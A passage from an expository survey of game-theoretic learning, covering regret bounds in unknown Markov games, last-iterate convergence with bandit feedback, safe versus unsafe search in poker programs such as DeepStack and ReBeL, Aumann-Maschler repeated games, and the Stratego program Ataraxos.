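Exp3 learns which single action is best, but most games involve a series of decisions. A *Markov game* consists of states, such as positions on a board. In each state both players act at once, and their actions determine the payoffs and the probability of each possible next state. Researchers usually divide play into episodes of H steps. In an *unknown* Markov game, the player starts without knowing the rules, and sees the states and its own payoffs but not the opponent's actions.

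Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, asked whether a player who never sees the opponent's actions can secure the minimax value. Such a player can't learn the rules and then solve the game, because the next state depends on the unseen actions, so even unlimited data would not reveal the rules. Their algorithm instead runs an Exp3-style update in every state. The loss of an action reflects its immediate payoff and the estimated value of the next state. A bonus keeps the estimates optimistic, especially for states the player has rarely visited.

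After K episodes, the total shortfall of Tian and colleagues' algorithm from the minimax value is of order K^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per episode falls as K^(−1/3). Because the algorithm ignores the opponents' actions, the bound does not depend on how many actions they have. Earlier methods observed and tabulated the opponents' joint actions, and their bounds grew with the number of joint actions, which is almost ten million for ten opponents with five actions each.

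Matching the best fixed policy in hindsight is much harder. Tian and colleagues show this with a game that works like a combination lock. The player must make the right binary choice at each of H steps, and a payoff comes only at the end. The opponent scrambles the states at random in every episode, so the player cannot tell whether it is on the right path. It has to guess the whole combination, as in a bandit problem with 2^H actions. Its regret over K episodes is at least of order √(2^H × K), or K if that is smaller. With 30 steps, the player needs something like a billion episodes before its average regret begins to fall. This result is consistent with the K^(2/3) bound on regret against the minimax value, which is a much lower benchmark here because an opponent with this much control could also withhold the payoff.

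*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (Bai, Jin and Yu, 2020) compares finding an equilibrium with finding a best response. An algorithm that controls both players can find an approximate equilibrium in a number of episodes that grows with S(A + B), where S is the number of states and A and B are the numbers of actions. Learning a best response to a fixed but unknown opponent is as hard, in the worst case, as learning parity with noise, which means finding a hidden set of bits from examples labeled by whether the set contains an odd or even number of ones, when some labels are wrong. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm exists for this problem.

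This obstacle is computational, so a player with unlimited computing power might overcome it. Liu and colleagues prove that the amount of data needed can also be an obstacle, even for a player who sees every opposing action. The opponent in their proof follows a fixed policy that depends on the whole history of the episode. Such an opponent can imitate an environment with hidden variables by choosing what happens next based on events that the current state does not show. In some games of constant size, regret against the best fixed policy that depends only on the current state is then at least of order min{2^H, K}. A similar bound holds if the opponent's policies depend only on the current state, but it picks one at random from a set of H policies in each episode.

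If the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode, including how it would have moved in situations that did not arise, an algorithm by Liu and colleagues achieves regret that grows only as √K against the best policy of this simple kind. Observing only the opponent's moves is not enough in these games. Even when the policy is revealed, the computation can be intractable, and competing with policies that use the whole history can still require exponentially many episodes.

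These are worst-case results about opponents built to be hard to learn. An opponent who sticks to one policy that depends only on the current state is effectively part of the environment, and ordinary reinforcement learning can find a best response to it. The results also do not rule out low regret in poker. Liu and colleagues note that CFR and related methods achieve low regret in games whose possible histories form a tree, although the tree can have exponentially many branches. The results do show that securing the minimax value can be far easier than exploiting an opponent, and that exploiting an opponent can require information about its policy that its moves alone do not provide.

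### What seeing the opponent's actions is worth

Exp3 secures v without seeing what the opponent does, but a player who sees it may learn faster. Researchers have measured this difference in speed most precisely for *last-iterate convergence*, in which the players' current strategies must approach an equilibrium. A good average strategy does not ensure this, as the rounds of rock-paper-scissors showed. Cai and colleagues note that the current strategies of many standard algorithms cycle or even behave chaotically. There is also no simple way to average the policies of two neural networks.

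The usual measure is the sum of the two players' exploitabilities, called the *exploitability gap* or *duality gap*. With bandit feedback and unseen actions, standard algorithms bring the gap of the average strategies down at a rate of t^(−1/2) after t rounds. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, prove that current strategies cannot do as well. They use a pair of games in which one player, the minimiser, chooses a row and tries to avoid losing. Its probabilities of losing a round, for one choice of their numbers, are:

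| | Game 1: left | Game 1: right | Game 2: left | Game 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 7/12 | 5/12 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Bottom | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The minimiser should choose top with probability 2/3 in game 1 and 2/5 in game 2, so it needs to find out which game it is in. The opponent's minimax strategy in both games is to choose left and right with equal probability. Against this strategy, top and bottom each lose half the time in either game. The minimiser's own results therefore reveal less about which game it is in as the opponent's play gets closer to this strategy.

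A minimiser that also sees the opponent's choices avoids this problem. It can look at just the rounds in which the players chose top and left, and check whether it lost 7/12 or 3/4 of them.

The same example explains the rate. Suppose the games differ by an amount ε and the opponent's strategy is a distance δ from its minimax strategy. Each round provides information of order (δε)², and the minimiser needs a total of about 1 to tell the games apart. If δ stays constant, the minimiser can detect differences as small as T^(−1/2) after T rounds. But if δ must shrink as t^(−1/4), the total information is of order ε²√T, and the smallest detectable difference is T^(−1/4). No algorithm can guarantee faster convergence with high probability. For the expected gap, the limit is slightly better, at t^(−1/3).

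One of the 2025 algorithms that reached these rates required the two players to share a random draw, and another needed a rough estimate of the match's length in advance. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues (2026) removed both requirements in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier*. Their algorithm adds a penalty that grows without limit as any action's probability approaches zero, which keeps the estimates from becoming too noisy.

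Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games...*, showed that players who see each other's actions can reach t^(−1/2) with high probability. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, then improved how the bound depends on d, the number of actions each player has. Apart from logarithmic factors, the rates are:

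| Result | Opponent's actions | Gap after t rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues, algorithm | Unseen | t^(−1/5) |
| Fiegel and colleagues (2025), limit with high probability | Unseen | t^(−1/4) |
| Fiegel and colleagues (2026), algorithm | Unseen | t^(−1/4) |
| Hait and colleagues, algorithm | Seen | d² × t^(−1/2) |
| Zhang, algorithm | Seen | d^(1/2) × t^(−1/2) |

Leaving aside the other factors, players need about 10,000 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01 when they see each other's actions and about 100 million when they do not. Zhang's rate is the best possible in both t and d, up to logarithmic factors.

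All of these algorithms assume an unknown payoff matrix with bounded payoffs, and each player sees a noisy payoff for the pair of actions drawn. The guarantees also assume that *both* players follow the prescribed procedure. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (Maiti, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also reaches a rate of t^(−1/4), and its players need not even know what actions the opponent has. But they observe the exact expected payoff of their mixed strategies instead of a noisy payoff, so the result is not directly comparable.

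Seeing the opponent's actions helps mainly because it lets a player reconstruct the game description. Hait and colleagues' algorithm uses those actions to label the payoffs, estimates the matrix, and plays the solution of a slightly modified version of the estimated game. It recalculates its strategy only about log t times in t rounds. The problem is still hard with labeled payoffs because the players can measure how exploitable one pair of actions is only by trying other pairs, some of which may be much worse. If the players simply mix random exploration into the best strategy found so far, Hait and colleagues can guarantee only a rate of t^(−1/4), even though the players see everything.

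In Zhang's algorithm, each player can calculate the other's current strategy exactly, because both run the same procedure on the same observations. Each therefore has a perfect policy model of the other. But this model is based on the assumption that the opponent follows the algorithm, and would be wrong otherwise.

Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, studies play against arbitrary opponents. For any fixed game, an algorithm that sees the opponent's actions can keep its total shortfall from v over T rounds to the order of (log T)², even if the opponent adapts to it. The constant depends on the game and may be large.

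Ito and colleagues show that in some games, a player who can't see the opponent's actions cannot avoid a shortfall of order √T. In their example, one of the player's two actions always averages 0, and the other averages −1 if the opponent takes a certain action and 0 otherwise. The opponent takes that action only once every √T rounds. The player's second action therefore loses an average of 1/√T per round, which is too little to detect through the noise in time. A player who sees the opponent's actions can examine the rare rounds separately, where the two choices differ by 1 on average.

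Even an accurate description of the game is not quite enough for the faster rate. Zhang reports an earlier finding by Arnab Maiti, Kevin Jamieson and Lillian Ratliff that a player who always uses the equilibrium of its estimated matrix can still lose on the order of √T, because an opponent can repeatedly exploit the same estimation error. Zhang's algorithm therefore adjusts its strategy after every opposing action, moving slightly towards whatever does well against that action. If the opponent favours some actions, the extra gain offsets the losses from estimation errors. This limited response to the opponent's habits reduces what the player loses while learning, but a player can still average v in the long run without it, as Exp3 does.

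## Acting on hidden information without knowing the opponent's strategy

The learning algorithms in the previous section can secure v without knowing the rules, and some of them never see what the opponent does. A poker player knows the rules and sees every bet, but not the opponent's cards. The best action often depends on those cards, so the player seems to have to infer them from the bets, and that inference depends on how this opponent bets. If the inference is unavoidable, even a cautious player needs a policy model in games with hidden information.

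### Bayes' rule and the missing strategy

In the king-and-jack game, let k be the probability that the bettor bets $10 with a king, and j the probability that it does so with a jack. The two cards are equally likely, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence,

probability of a king after a $10 bet = k / (k + j)

As before, the caller should fold if this is above 6/11 and call if it is below. But it depends on k and j, which make up the bettor's strategy, and the caller does not know them.

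In larger games, each player's inferences depend on the other's. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017), in *DeepStack*, explain that what an opponent's bets reveal depends on what the opponent knows about the player's cards, which depends in turn on what the player's own bets have revealed. Li, Langbort and Shamma (2017), in *Security Strategies of Both Players in Asymmetric Information Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, describe the general difficulty as a coupling in which belief and strategy depend on each other. Some researchers avoid this circularity by assuming that the players know each other's strategies. Orpa and Li (2020), in *LP Formulations of sufficient statistic based strategies*, object that this assumption is hard to satisfy in zero-sum games, since the attacker and the defender of a network, for example, will not share their plans.

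A player with a precomputed minimax strategy can skip the inference altogether. The caller's strategy is to call a $10 bet one time in four and to call every $1 bet. Against it, the bettor's average profits in dollars are:

| | Bets $10 | Bets $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a king | 1/4 × 11 + 3/4 × 1 = 3.50 | 2 |
| Holds a jack | 1/4 × (−11) + 3/4 × 1 = −2 | −2 |

Whatever k and j are, the bettor averages at most $3.50 with a king and at most −$2 with a jack, which comes to at most 75 cents a hand overall. The caller does not need to estimate which card the bettor holds.

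The poker program Slumbot, which won the 2018 Annual Computer Poker Competition, looks up each action in a table that it computed in advance. In *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020) tested it against their own copy of DeepStack, which calculates its strategy during play. Over 150,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the copy lost by an average of 63 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand) per hand, with a standard error of 40 thousandths. The result is too uncertain to show that Slumbot is the better player, but it shows that a program can compete at this level without calculating any probabilities for the opponent's cards during play.

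The table has a different weakness, which is that its strategy has gaps. This form of poker has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, so designers have to shrink the game before solving it. Moravčík and colleagues report that an opponent with access to Slumbot's strategy could win at least 4.02 big blinds per hand from it, more than five times what a player loses by folding every hand. To close the gaps, a program has to calculate a strategy during play for the situation that has arisen, which brings back the problem of the unknown cards.

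### Unsafe search

A chess program starts its look-ahead search from the position on the board. A poker program that searches also has to specify how likely each hidden hand is. An obvious way to calculate these probabilities is to assume that the opponent has followed an equilibrium strategy so far and apply Bayes' rule.

Brown and colleagues use double-stakes rock-paper-scissors to show why this fails. Player 1 chooses first, and player 2 then chooses without seeing that choice. Suppose player 2's program calculates that player 1 plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4001, 0.3999 and 0.2, which is almost exactly the equilibrium. Against those probabilities, paper and rock each earn 0.0001 points on average, and scissors loses 0.0004. A search that relies on the calculation can settle on always playing paper, as it does in their example. An opponent who anticipates this will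 play scissors and win 2 points every round.

A more accurate calculation would not help, because a best response to an equilibrium strategy need not itself be an equilibrium strategy. Every action earns 0 against the exact equilibrium strategy, so nothing makes the search return the right mixture. Zarick and colleagues describe the same failure in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a player who correctly assumes that the opponent chooses each action with equal probability may decide to show rock every time.

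The caller in the king-and-jack game faces the same problem. Against the bettor's equilibrium strategy, the probability of a king is exactly 6/11, so calling and folding each lose $1 on average, and a search could return either one. If the caller always folds, the bettor can bet $10 with every card and win $1 a hand instead of 75 cents. If the caller always calls, the bettor can bet $10 with kings and $1 with jacks, and win an average of $4.50. Assuming that the opponent plays perfectly therefore removes the protection that the minimax strategy gave here.

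Researchers call this *unsafe search*. A search is *safe* if its output is, on average, an equilibrium strategy. Any single output need not be an equilibrium strategy. Brown and colleagues point out that in double-stakes rock-paper-scissors, a program may return "always rock" as long as it does so 40 percent of the time.

### Re-solving from the opponent's values

Suppose the caller has forgotten how often to call but remembers the two limits from the table of profits, $3.50 for a bettor with a king and −$2 for a bettor with a jack. If it calls a $10 bet with probability c, the bettor averages 11c + (1 − c) = 1 + 10c with a king and −11c + (1 − c) = 1 − 12c with a jack. To stay within the limits, the caller needs

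1 + 10c ≤ 3.5 and 1 − 12c ≤ −2

The first condition requires c to be at most 1/4 and the second requires it to be at least 1/4, so c must be 1/4. The caller finds its minimax strategy without using k, j or the probability of a king.

The caller can also use the limits to answer a bet it never prepared for. If the rules turned out to allow a $5 bet, the conditions would be 1 + 5c ≤ 3.5 and 1 − 7c ≤ −2, and any calling probability from 3/7 to 1/2 would satisfy both. The bettor would then gain nothing from the new option with either card.

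DeepStack plays a whole game of poker in this way, by a method that Moravčík and colleagues call *continual re-solving*. It never stores a complete strategy. Between decisions, it remembers only two lists, each with an entry for every one of the 1,326 two-card hands. One is its own range, the probability that it would hold each hand given its strategy and the play so far. The other contains the opponent's counterfactual values, or what each hand would be worth to an opponent that had played to reach this point. At the start of a game, DeepStack's range is uniform and the second list holds the value of being dealt each hand. Three rules then update the lists:

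- *DeepStack acts.* It replaces the opponent's values with those it has just calculated for the action it chose. It updates its own range by Bayes' rule, which it can do because it knows its own strategy.
- *The dealer reveals a card.* It replaces the opponent's values with those it calculated for that card, and sets the probability of any hand that has become impossible to zero.
- *The opponent acts.* It changes neither list.

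The third rule is surprising, because the opponent's bets are the main evidence about its cards. The king-and-jack game shows why the rule works. The limits of $3.50 and −$2 are the most the bettor could have earned with each card by making the best bet for that card. If the caller's reply to the actual bet keeps both cards within those limits, that bet was no better for the bettor than its best alternative, so the caller has nothing to correct. Moravčík and colleagues prove more generally that the program's exploitability does not rise as long as each hand stays within the value of the opponent's best available action.

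DeepStack tracks its own range, the probability of each hand it could be holding, because the value of any opposing hand depends on those probabilities. It has to choose action probabilities for every hand it could have, not just the one it has, since its bets would otherwise reveal its cards to an opponent who knew its strategy. The opponent is assumed to know that strategy, so the range is what such an opponent would believe about DeepStack's hand.

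If the program uses T iterations of counterfactual regret minimisation for each decision, and the neural network that it uses to estimate values beyond its search depth has an error below ε, Moravčík and colleagues prove that

exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. No term in the bound refers to the real opponent's strategy. To act within about five seconds, however, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, which invalidates the proof for the program as it actually plays. Moravčík and colleagues therefore tested it with an algorithm that looks for simple ways to exploit a known strategy. The algorithm lost to DeepStack by more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a more thorough search might still find weaknesses.

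DeepStack also beat a group of 33 professional players over 44,852 hands, by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Professionals consider 50 thousandths a sizable margin. Zarick and colleagues caution that many of these opponents used strategies that were far from sound, so the size of the win is weaker evidence about DeepStack's play than the attempt to exploit DeepStack.

### The ranges inside the solver

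DeepStack does not track the opponent's range from move to move, but its solver constructs one during every calculation. The solver works on a modified game in which a simulated opponent receives a random hand and can either take the stored value for that hand and leave, or continue into the present situation. The simulated opponent leaves when continuing would be worth less than the stored value, and the hands with which it continues make up a range.

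In the king-and-jack game, the simulated bettor can take $3.50 with a king or −$2 with a jack, or continue with a $10 bet. Continuing is better than taking the fixed amount only with a king if the caller calls too often, and only with a jack if it calls too rarely. The strategies balance when the caller calls one time in four and 6/11 of the continuing hands are kings. The solver recovers the equilibrium probability of 6/11 from the limits alone. It would get the same number if the real bettor bet $10 only with kings, because the calculation uses no information about the real bettor.

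To save time on its first action in each betting round, DeepStack starts the solver with an estimate of the opponent's range from its last calculation in the previous round. If the opponent has already acted in the new round, the program deals the simulated opponent a hand from a mixture of 90 percent estimated range and 10 percent uniform range. The simulated opponent can still leave, so the guarantee still holds. If DeepStack acts first, it uses a more aggressive method that forces the simulated opponent to continue 90 percent of the time with a hand from the estimated range. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this method loses the guarantee when the estimate is wrong, so Brown and colleagues list DeepStack among the programs that use unsafe search at least in part. Even then, the estimate comes from DeepStack's own calculations and includes no record of this opponent's past play.

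### A game that only one player can identify

A hand of poker ends after a few bets, which limits how much either player can learn from the other. The problem of inference is sharper when two players repeat the same game many times and only one of them knows which game it is. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of such games in the 1960s. Pahl (2023), in *Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-Sum Games*, gives a small example with two possible *states*:

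| | State 1: left | State 1: right | State 2: left | State 2: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A fair coin picks the state once, before the first round. The row player is informed of the result and the column player is not. In every round, the informed player chooses top or bottom, and the uninformed player chooses left or right and pays the amount in the table. Both players see the actions, but the uninformed player does not find out what it has paid. *Efficient Strategy Computation in Zero-Sum Asymmetric Repeated Games* (Li and Shamma, 2017) gives the practical example of someone jamming a wireless sensor network, who may see which channel the network uses but be unable to measure how much data gets through.

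The informed player can score only with top in state 1 and only with bottom in state 2. How much a top reveals about the state depends on that player's strategy. If the informed player always chooses the action that can score, a single top proves that the state is 1, but if it tosses a coin in both states, top gives no information about the state. An uninformed player who assumes the first strategy will see top in the opening round and choose right from then on, to avoid conceding a point in state 1. In state 2, the informed player can exploit this by opening with top and then always playing bottom, which wins 1 point in every later round.

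In a single round, the informed player can average 1/2 by choosing top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. If it did this in every round against someone who knew its strategy, it would reveal the state in the first round and get nothing after that. It can instead ignore what it knows. If q is the probability of state 1, the average of the two payoff tables gives q for top and left, 1 − q for bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. The value of this average game is q(1 − q). With q = 1/2, the informed player can guarantee an average of 1/4 a round by tossing a coin each time to choose between top and bottom.

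By Aumann and Maschler's theorem, the best the informed player can do in the long run is the value of the repeated game, which is the smallest concave function of q that is nowhere below the value without disclosure. (A function is concave if no straight line between two points on its graph goes above the graph.) Since q(1 − q) is already concave, the long-run value here is 1/4, and the informed player cannot gain on average from revealing anything. Pahl calculates that a partial disclosure moving an observer's probability of state 1 to either 1/4 or 3/4 would reduce what the informed player can guarantee to 3/16.

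### Two running totals

The theorem also implies that the uninformed player can limit its average loss to 1/4. Choosing left half the time does this in the average game, but not here, because the informed player can match its action to the state. It can always choose top in state 1 and bottom in state 2, so the uninformed player loses 1/2 per round in either state. No other constant strategy does better, because choosing left with probability y loses y per round in state 1 and 1 − y in state 2, which averages 1/2.

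A strategy that responds to the informed player's actions does succeed. The uninformed player keeps two running totals, one for each state. After each round, it works out how much its own mixture would have lost on average in each state against the action it saw, and adds these amounts to the totals. It also gives each state an allowance of 1/4 a round. It then chooses its next mixture as follows:

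1. Calculate how far each total exceeds the allowance so far, counting a negative excess as 0.
2. Choose left with a probability equal to state 2's share of the combined excess, and right with a probability equal to state 1's share.
3. If neither total exceeds the allowance, toss a coin.

The rule protects whichever state is over its allowance. When state 1's total is too high, for example, the player favours right, which costs nothing in state 1. The first six rounds might go like this:

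| Round | Probability of left | Informed player's action | Total for state 1 | Total for state 2 | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Top | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0 | Bottom | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | Bottom | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | Top | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | Bottom | 1.5 | 2 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 3/4 | Top | 2.25 | 2 | 1.5 |

After round 5, for instance, state 1 is 0.25 over the allowance and state 2 is 0.75 over, so the player chooses left with probability 3/4.

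Both totals in this example are above the allowance, but they cannot stay far above it relative to the number of rounds. Let w be state 1's share of the combined excess, so that the player chooses left with probability 1 − w. If the informed player chooses top, state 1's total rises by 1 − w, and if it chooses bottom, state 2's total rises by w. Weighting each rise by the state's share gives w(1 − w) in both cases, which is at most 1/4, the amount the allowance rises each round. The sum of the squares of the two excesses therefore grows by at most 5/8 a round, the largest possible squared change in a single round. After T rounds, neither excess can exceed √(5T/8), so over 10,000 rounds the player's expected loss is at most 0.258 a round in either state, whatever the informed player does. The rule applies a general method for controlling several totals at once, which the mathematician David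 Blackwell published in 1956.

The allowances depend on the prior probability of the states. Pahl shows that if state 1 had a probability of 1/5, suitable allowances would be 16/25 in state 1 and 1/25 in state 2. Their average, weighted by the probabilities of the states, is 4/25, the value of that game. The prior is part of the game description, and the player uses it once, before the first round.

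The share w resembles a belief because the player chooses the mixture that would be minimax in the average game if state 1 had probability w, but it does not estimate the state. In the table, w is 1 before round 2 and 0 before round 3, although a single play of bottom by an opponent with an unknown strategy cannot prove which state is true. The informed player can push w in either direction whatever the true state is, and the limit on losses still holds.

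### The dual game

Li and Shamma explain why such totals can replace a belief, using a construction they credit to Bernard De Meyer. In the *dual game*, the informed player, rather than a coin toss, chooses the state, and it receives an extra payment that depends on its choice. So the uninformed player has no prior to update and has to be ready for every state. With the correct payments, the uninformed player's minimax strategy in the dual game is also minimax in the original game. The correct payment for each state is minus the most the uninformed player can lose in that state when it plays its minimax strategy. In the long-run version of the two-state example, this is −1/4 for each state.

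Li and Shamma call the resulting numbers *regrets*. The regret for a state measures the uninformed player's accumulated loss there against the loss that its strategy allows. In their version of the game, later rounds count for less, and the regret for each state is updated by

new regret = (old regret + λ × expected loss in this round) / (1 − λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly the rounds lose importance. The expected loss depends on the payoff table for that state, the informed player's action and the uninformed player's own mixture. The informed player's strategy does not appear. Updating a belief, by contrast, requires the probability that the informed player would have chosen this action in each state.

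The informed player knows those probabilities because the strategy is its own. Although it already knows the state, its minimax strategy keeps track of what an observer who knew the strategy would believe about the state, because this belief measures how much the player has revealed. The uninformed player keeps track of the regrets instead.

Li and colleagues extend the result to games of fixed length in which the informed player controls how the state changes over time. The uninformed player still has a minimax strategy that depends only on the regrets and the number of rounds left. When it cannot compute the next belief, it can compute the worst case for each state instead. The linear programs for both papers' games grow exponentially with the number of rounds, so the researchers use approximations for long games.

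Orpa and Li study games in which both players have private information, as in poker. Neither player can compute the beliefs about both players' states, because the belief about each player's state depends on that player's strategy, and neither knows the other's strategy. But each player can track the probabilities that an observer who knew its strategy would assign to its own possible states, along with a payoff for each of the opponent's possible states. These two lists are enough to play a minimax strategy. DeepStack's own range and its list of opponent values are the same two kinds of object, although its designers derived them differently.

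### Searching from a randomly chosen iteration

Brown and colleagues' solution keeps explicit probabilities for the opponent's cards. To explain the idea behind their program, ReBeL, they describe a game in which each of two players receives one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, the players cannot see their own cards, but a referee can. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card, and the referee draws an action using the probabilities for the card the player holds. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities for both players' cards.

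If the players know each other's strategies, the two games are strategically identical, because the players learn nothing new from the announcements. The modified game has no private information, though, so a program can search it somewhat as it would search chess. A position consists of the public events so far and 104 probabilities, one for each card that each player might hold. Brown and colleagues call this a *public belief state*.

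In training, ReBeL plays both sides, so it has both strategies and can calculate the public belief state exactly. Against a human, it doesn't have the opponent's strategy, so it substitutes one from its own solver. It picks one of the solver's iterations at random, assumes that all players have been following the strategies from that iteration, and searches from the resulting beliefs.

Double-stakes rock-paper-scissors shows why the random choice matters. Suppose the solver adjusts player 1's strategy by regret matching, and in each iteration player 2 gives a best response to it:

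| Iteration | Player 1's strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Player 2's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | Rock |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.80, 0 | Scissors |
| 3 | 0.87, 0.13, 0 | Paper |

An opponent could exploit any one of these responses if it knew which was coming, but their average over many iterations approaches the minimax strategy (0.4, 0.4, 0.2). Player 2 has no regret against any fixed action because it gives the best response every time, and regret matching drives player 1's regret per iteration towards zero. By the identity in the previous section, both average strategies must then approach minimax strategies. If player 2 picks one of many iterations at random and plays its response from that iteration, it therefore plays close to the minimax strategy, even though each search makes a specific assumption about player 1.

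Brown and colleagues prove that this method keeps ReBeL's play close to an equilibrium strategy in every two-player zero-sum game, whatever the real opponent does. The proof assumes that the value network is accurate and that the solver runs for enough iterations. The opponent may even know the algorithm, as long as it does not know which iteration the program drew. In practice, the program may draw an early iteration with a very poor strategy, and Brown and colleagues reduce this risk by using a solver that gives early iterations little or no weight.

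They also report that ReBeL beat Dong Kim, a leading professional at two-player no-limit hold'em, by 165 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 69. The method is less practical in games such as Recon Chess, where players see little of each other's moves, because a public belief state then contains too many probabilities.

ReBeL's probabilities for the opponent's cards are correct for a simulated opponent who follows the strategy that the program sampled. The proof requires only this, so it holds even if the probabilities are badly wrong about the actual opponent.

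### What hidden information does and does not force

A player can secure the value of a game with hidden information without a policy model or a mental-state model of the real opponent. Slumbot's table, DeepStack's stored values, the two running totals and ReBeL's random iterations all work without estimates of the opponent's behavior, goals or skill. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* presents this as an attraction of minimax play, because researchers can concentrate on finding near-optimal strategies instead of on the distribution of opponents a program might meet.

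A player does not strictly need beliefs about hidden information either, since it can follow a precomputed table or keep running totals without assigning any probability to the opponent's cards or the state. Programs that search during play do construct such beliefs, because the search requires a set of hands to consider and a weight for each. But those beliefs describe a simulated opponent, so neither DeepStack nor ReBeL would have to revise anything if a new player took over halfway through a match.

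The game description, however, can become more important when information is hidden. An Exp3 player can secure v without knowing the rules because it observes its own payoffs. In the two-state game, the uninformed player never observes its losses, so it cannot learn from experience which actions lead to large ones. It cannot keep its totals without the list of possible states and the payoff table for each one. DeepStack likewise needs a value for every hand the opponent could hold, including hands the opponent would never have played this way.

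These methods give up the profit from knowing the real probabilities. Suppose the bettor in the king-and-jack game bets $10 only with kings and $1 with every jack. The minimax caller still calls one $10 bet in four and loses an average of 75 cents a hand, but it would win an average of 50 cents if it folded to every $10 bet. The caller might discover from its own losses that folding is better, as an Exp3 player would, but to infer from the bet itself that the bettor must have a king, it needs to know k and j, or at least their ratio.

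## Strong programs that do not adapt to their opponents

DeepStack and ReBeL keep track of every hand the opponent could hold. This is practical in Texas hold'em, which has 1,326 two-card hands, but not in the board game Stratego, where the hidden pieces have more than 10³³ possible arrangements. For games this large, researchers train neural networks through self-play, usually without a proof that the resulting strategy comes close to guaranteeing v. Some of these programs beat the best human players without adapting to them, but others lose almost every game to an opponent who has found a way to exploit their weaknesses.

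### Ataraxos

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. A piece attacks by moving onto an enemy piece. The players then reveal both pieces, and the lower-ranking one usually leaves the board. Until a piece is revealed, the opponent can only guess its rank from its position and movements.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) presents Ataraxos, the first program to outplay the best humans at Stratego. In a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, it won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. The series lasted three weeks, so Niemeijer had time to prepare between games, and he earned an extra $100 for each win. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could expect any weakness he found to remain in the next game. Vincent de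 Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for Ataraxos. At the 2025 world championship, where anyone attending could play against it, the program won 38 of 40 games.

Ataraxos has three main components:

- The *policy–value network* gives a probability for each possible move and predicts the result of the game. It learned by playing against itself, starting with no knowledge of strategy. A similar network learned alongside it to arrange the pieces.
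- The *belief network* predicts the opponent's hidden pieces from what the player can see.
- The *search* uses both networks to improve each move during play.

Self-play tends to go in circles when information is hidden, much as regret matching drifted from rock to paper and towards scissors. To dampen this, Sokota and colleagues started training with large changes to the program's strategy and a strong incentive to play randomly, then reduced both over time. When they reduced the incentive too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then stopped learning, and was often easy to exploit.

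For each move in a match, the search works as follows:

1. The belief network generates possible identities for the opponent's hidden pieces.
2. From these positions, the program tries each candidate move and plays on for up to 40 moves, using its own network for both sides.
3. It averages the network's predictions of the final result for each candidate.
4. It shifts the network's original probabilities towards the candidates with the best averages, with a penalty for shifting them too far, and draws a move at random from the new probabilities.

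The belief network was trained entirely on games between copies of Ataraxos, in which the true identity of every piece was available, so it models Ataraxos rather than Niemeijer. It predicts which hidden pieces Ataraxos would have if it had made the opponent's moves. For example, if Ataraxos mostly retreats from a revealed Major with weaker pieces, the network will predict that a hidden piece retreating from one is weaker, even against a human who likes to bluff by retreating with a General. Sokota and colleagues note that the averages in step 3 estimate what each move would be worth in self-play, whatever strategy the real opponent follows.

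A program that does not adapt still responds to its opponent's moves. Ataraxos's inputs include the last 32 moves and, for each piece, whether it has moved, threatened another piece, fled from a threat or passed up a chance to attack. The program processes this record of the opponent's behaviour with networks trained only on games against itself. It carries nothing over to the next game, so it would have continued with the same strategy if another player had replaced Niemeijer after ten games.

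Sokota and colleagues measured what different parts of the search contribute. They used Elo ratings, a scale on which a 100-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 64 percent:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Full search | 2218 |
| Search with beliefs that assume a randomly playing opponent | 2148 |
| No search | 2095 |
| Search without the penalty in step 4 | 1733 |

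The search was better than no search even when its beliefs assumed an opponent who arranges and moves pieces at random. Using the learned beliefs instead added about 70 points, although the margins of error overlap slightly. Removing the penalty hurt performance far more, because the search then favoured whatever worked best against a copy of the program, including tactics that relied on the copy's quirks and failed against other opponents. Unsafe search in poker has a similar problem.

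The researchers also built a version for Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side. Without search, it beat Niemeijer by 26 wins to 21, with 3 draws. He then played another 50 games against the version with search, which arranged its pieces in the same way and played in a similar style, and lost by 31 to 14, with 5 draws. His practice against the first version was not enough for him to beat the second, but the two series cannot show how much it helped, because search had made the program stronger.

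These matches are good evidence that a program can beat the best human players without a policy model of them. They are weaker evidence that such a program has low exploitability. Niemeijer had 20 games to look for a weakness in the full game, whereas a program trained to attack Ataraxos could play millions.

### Generals.io

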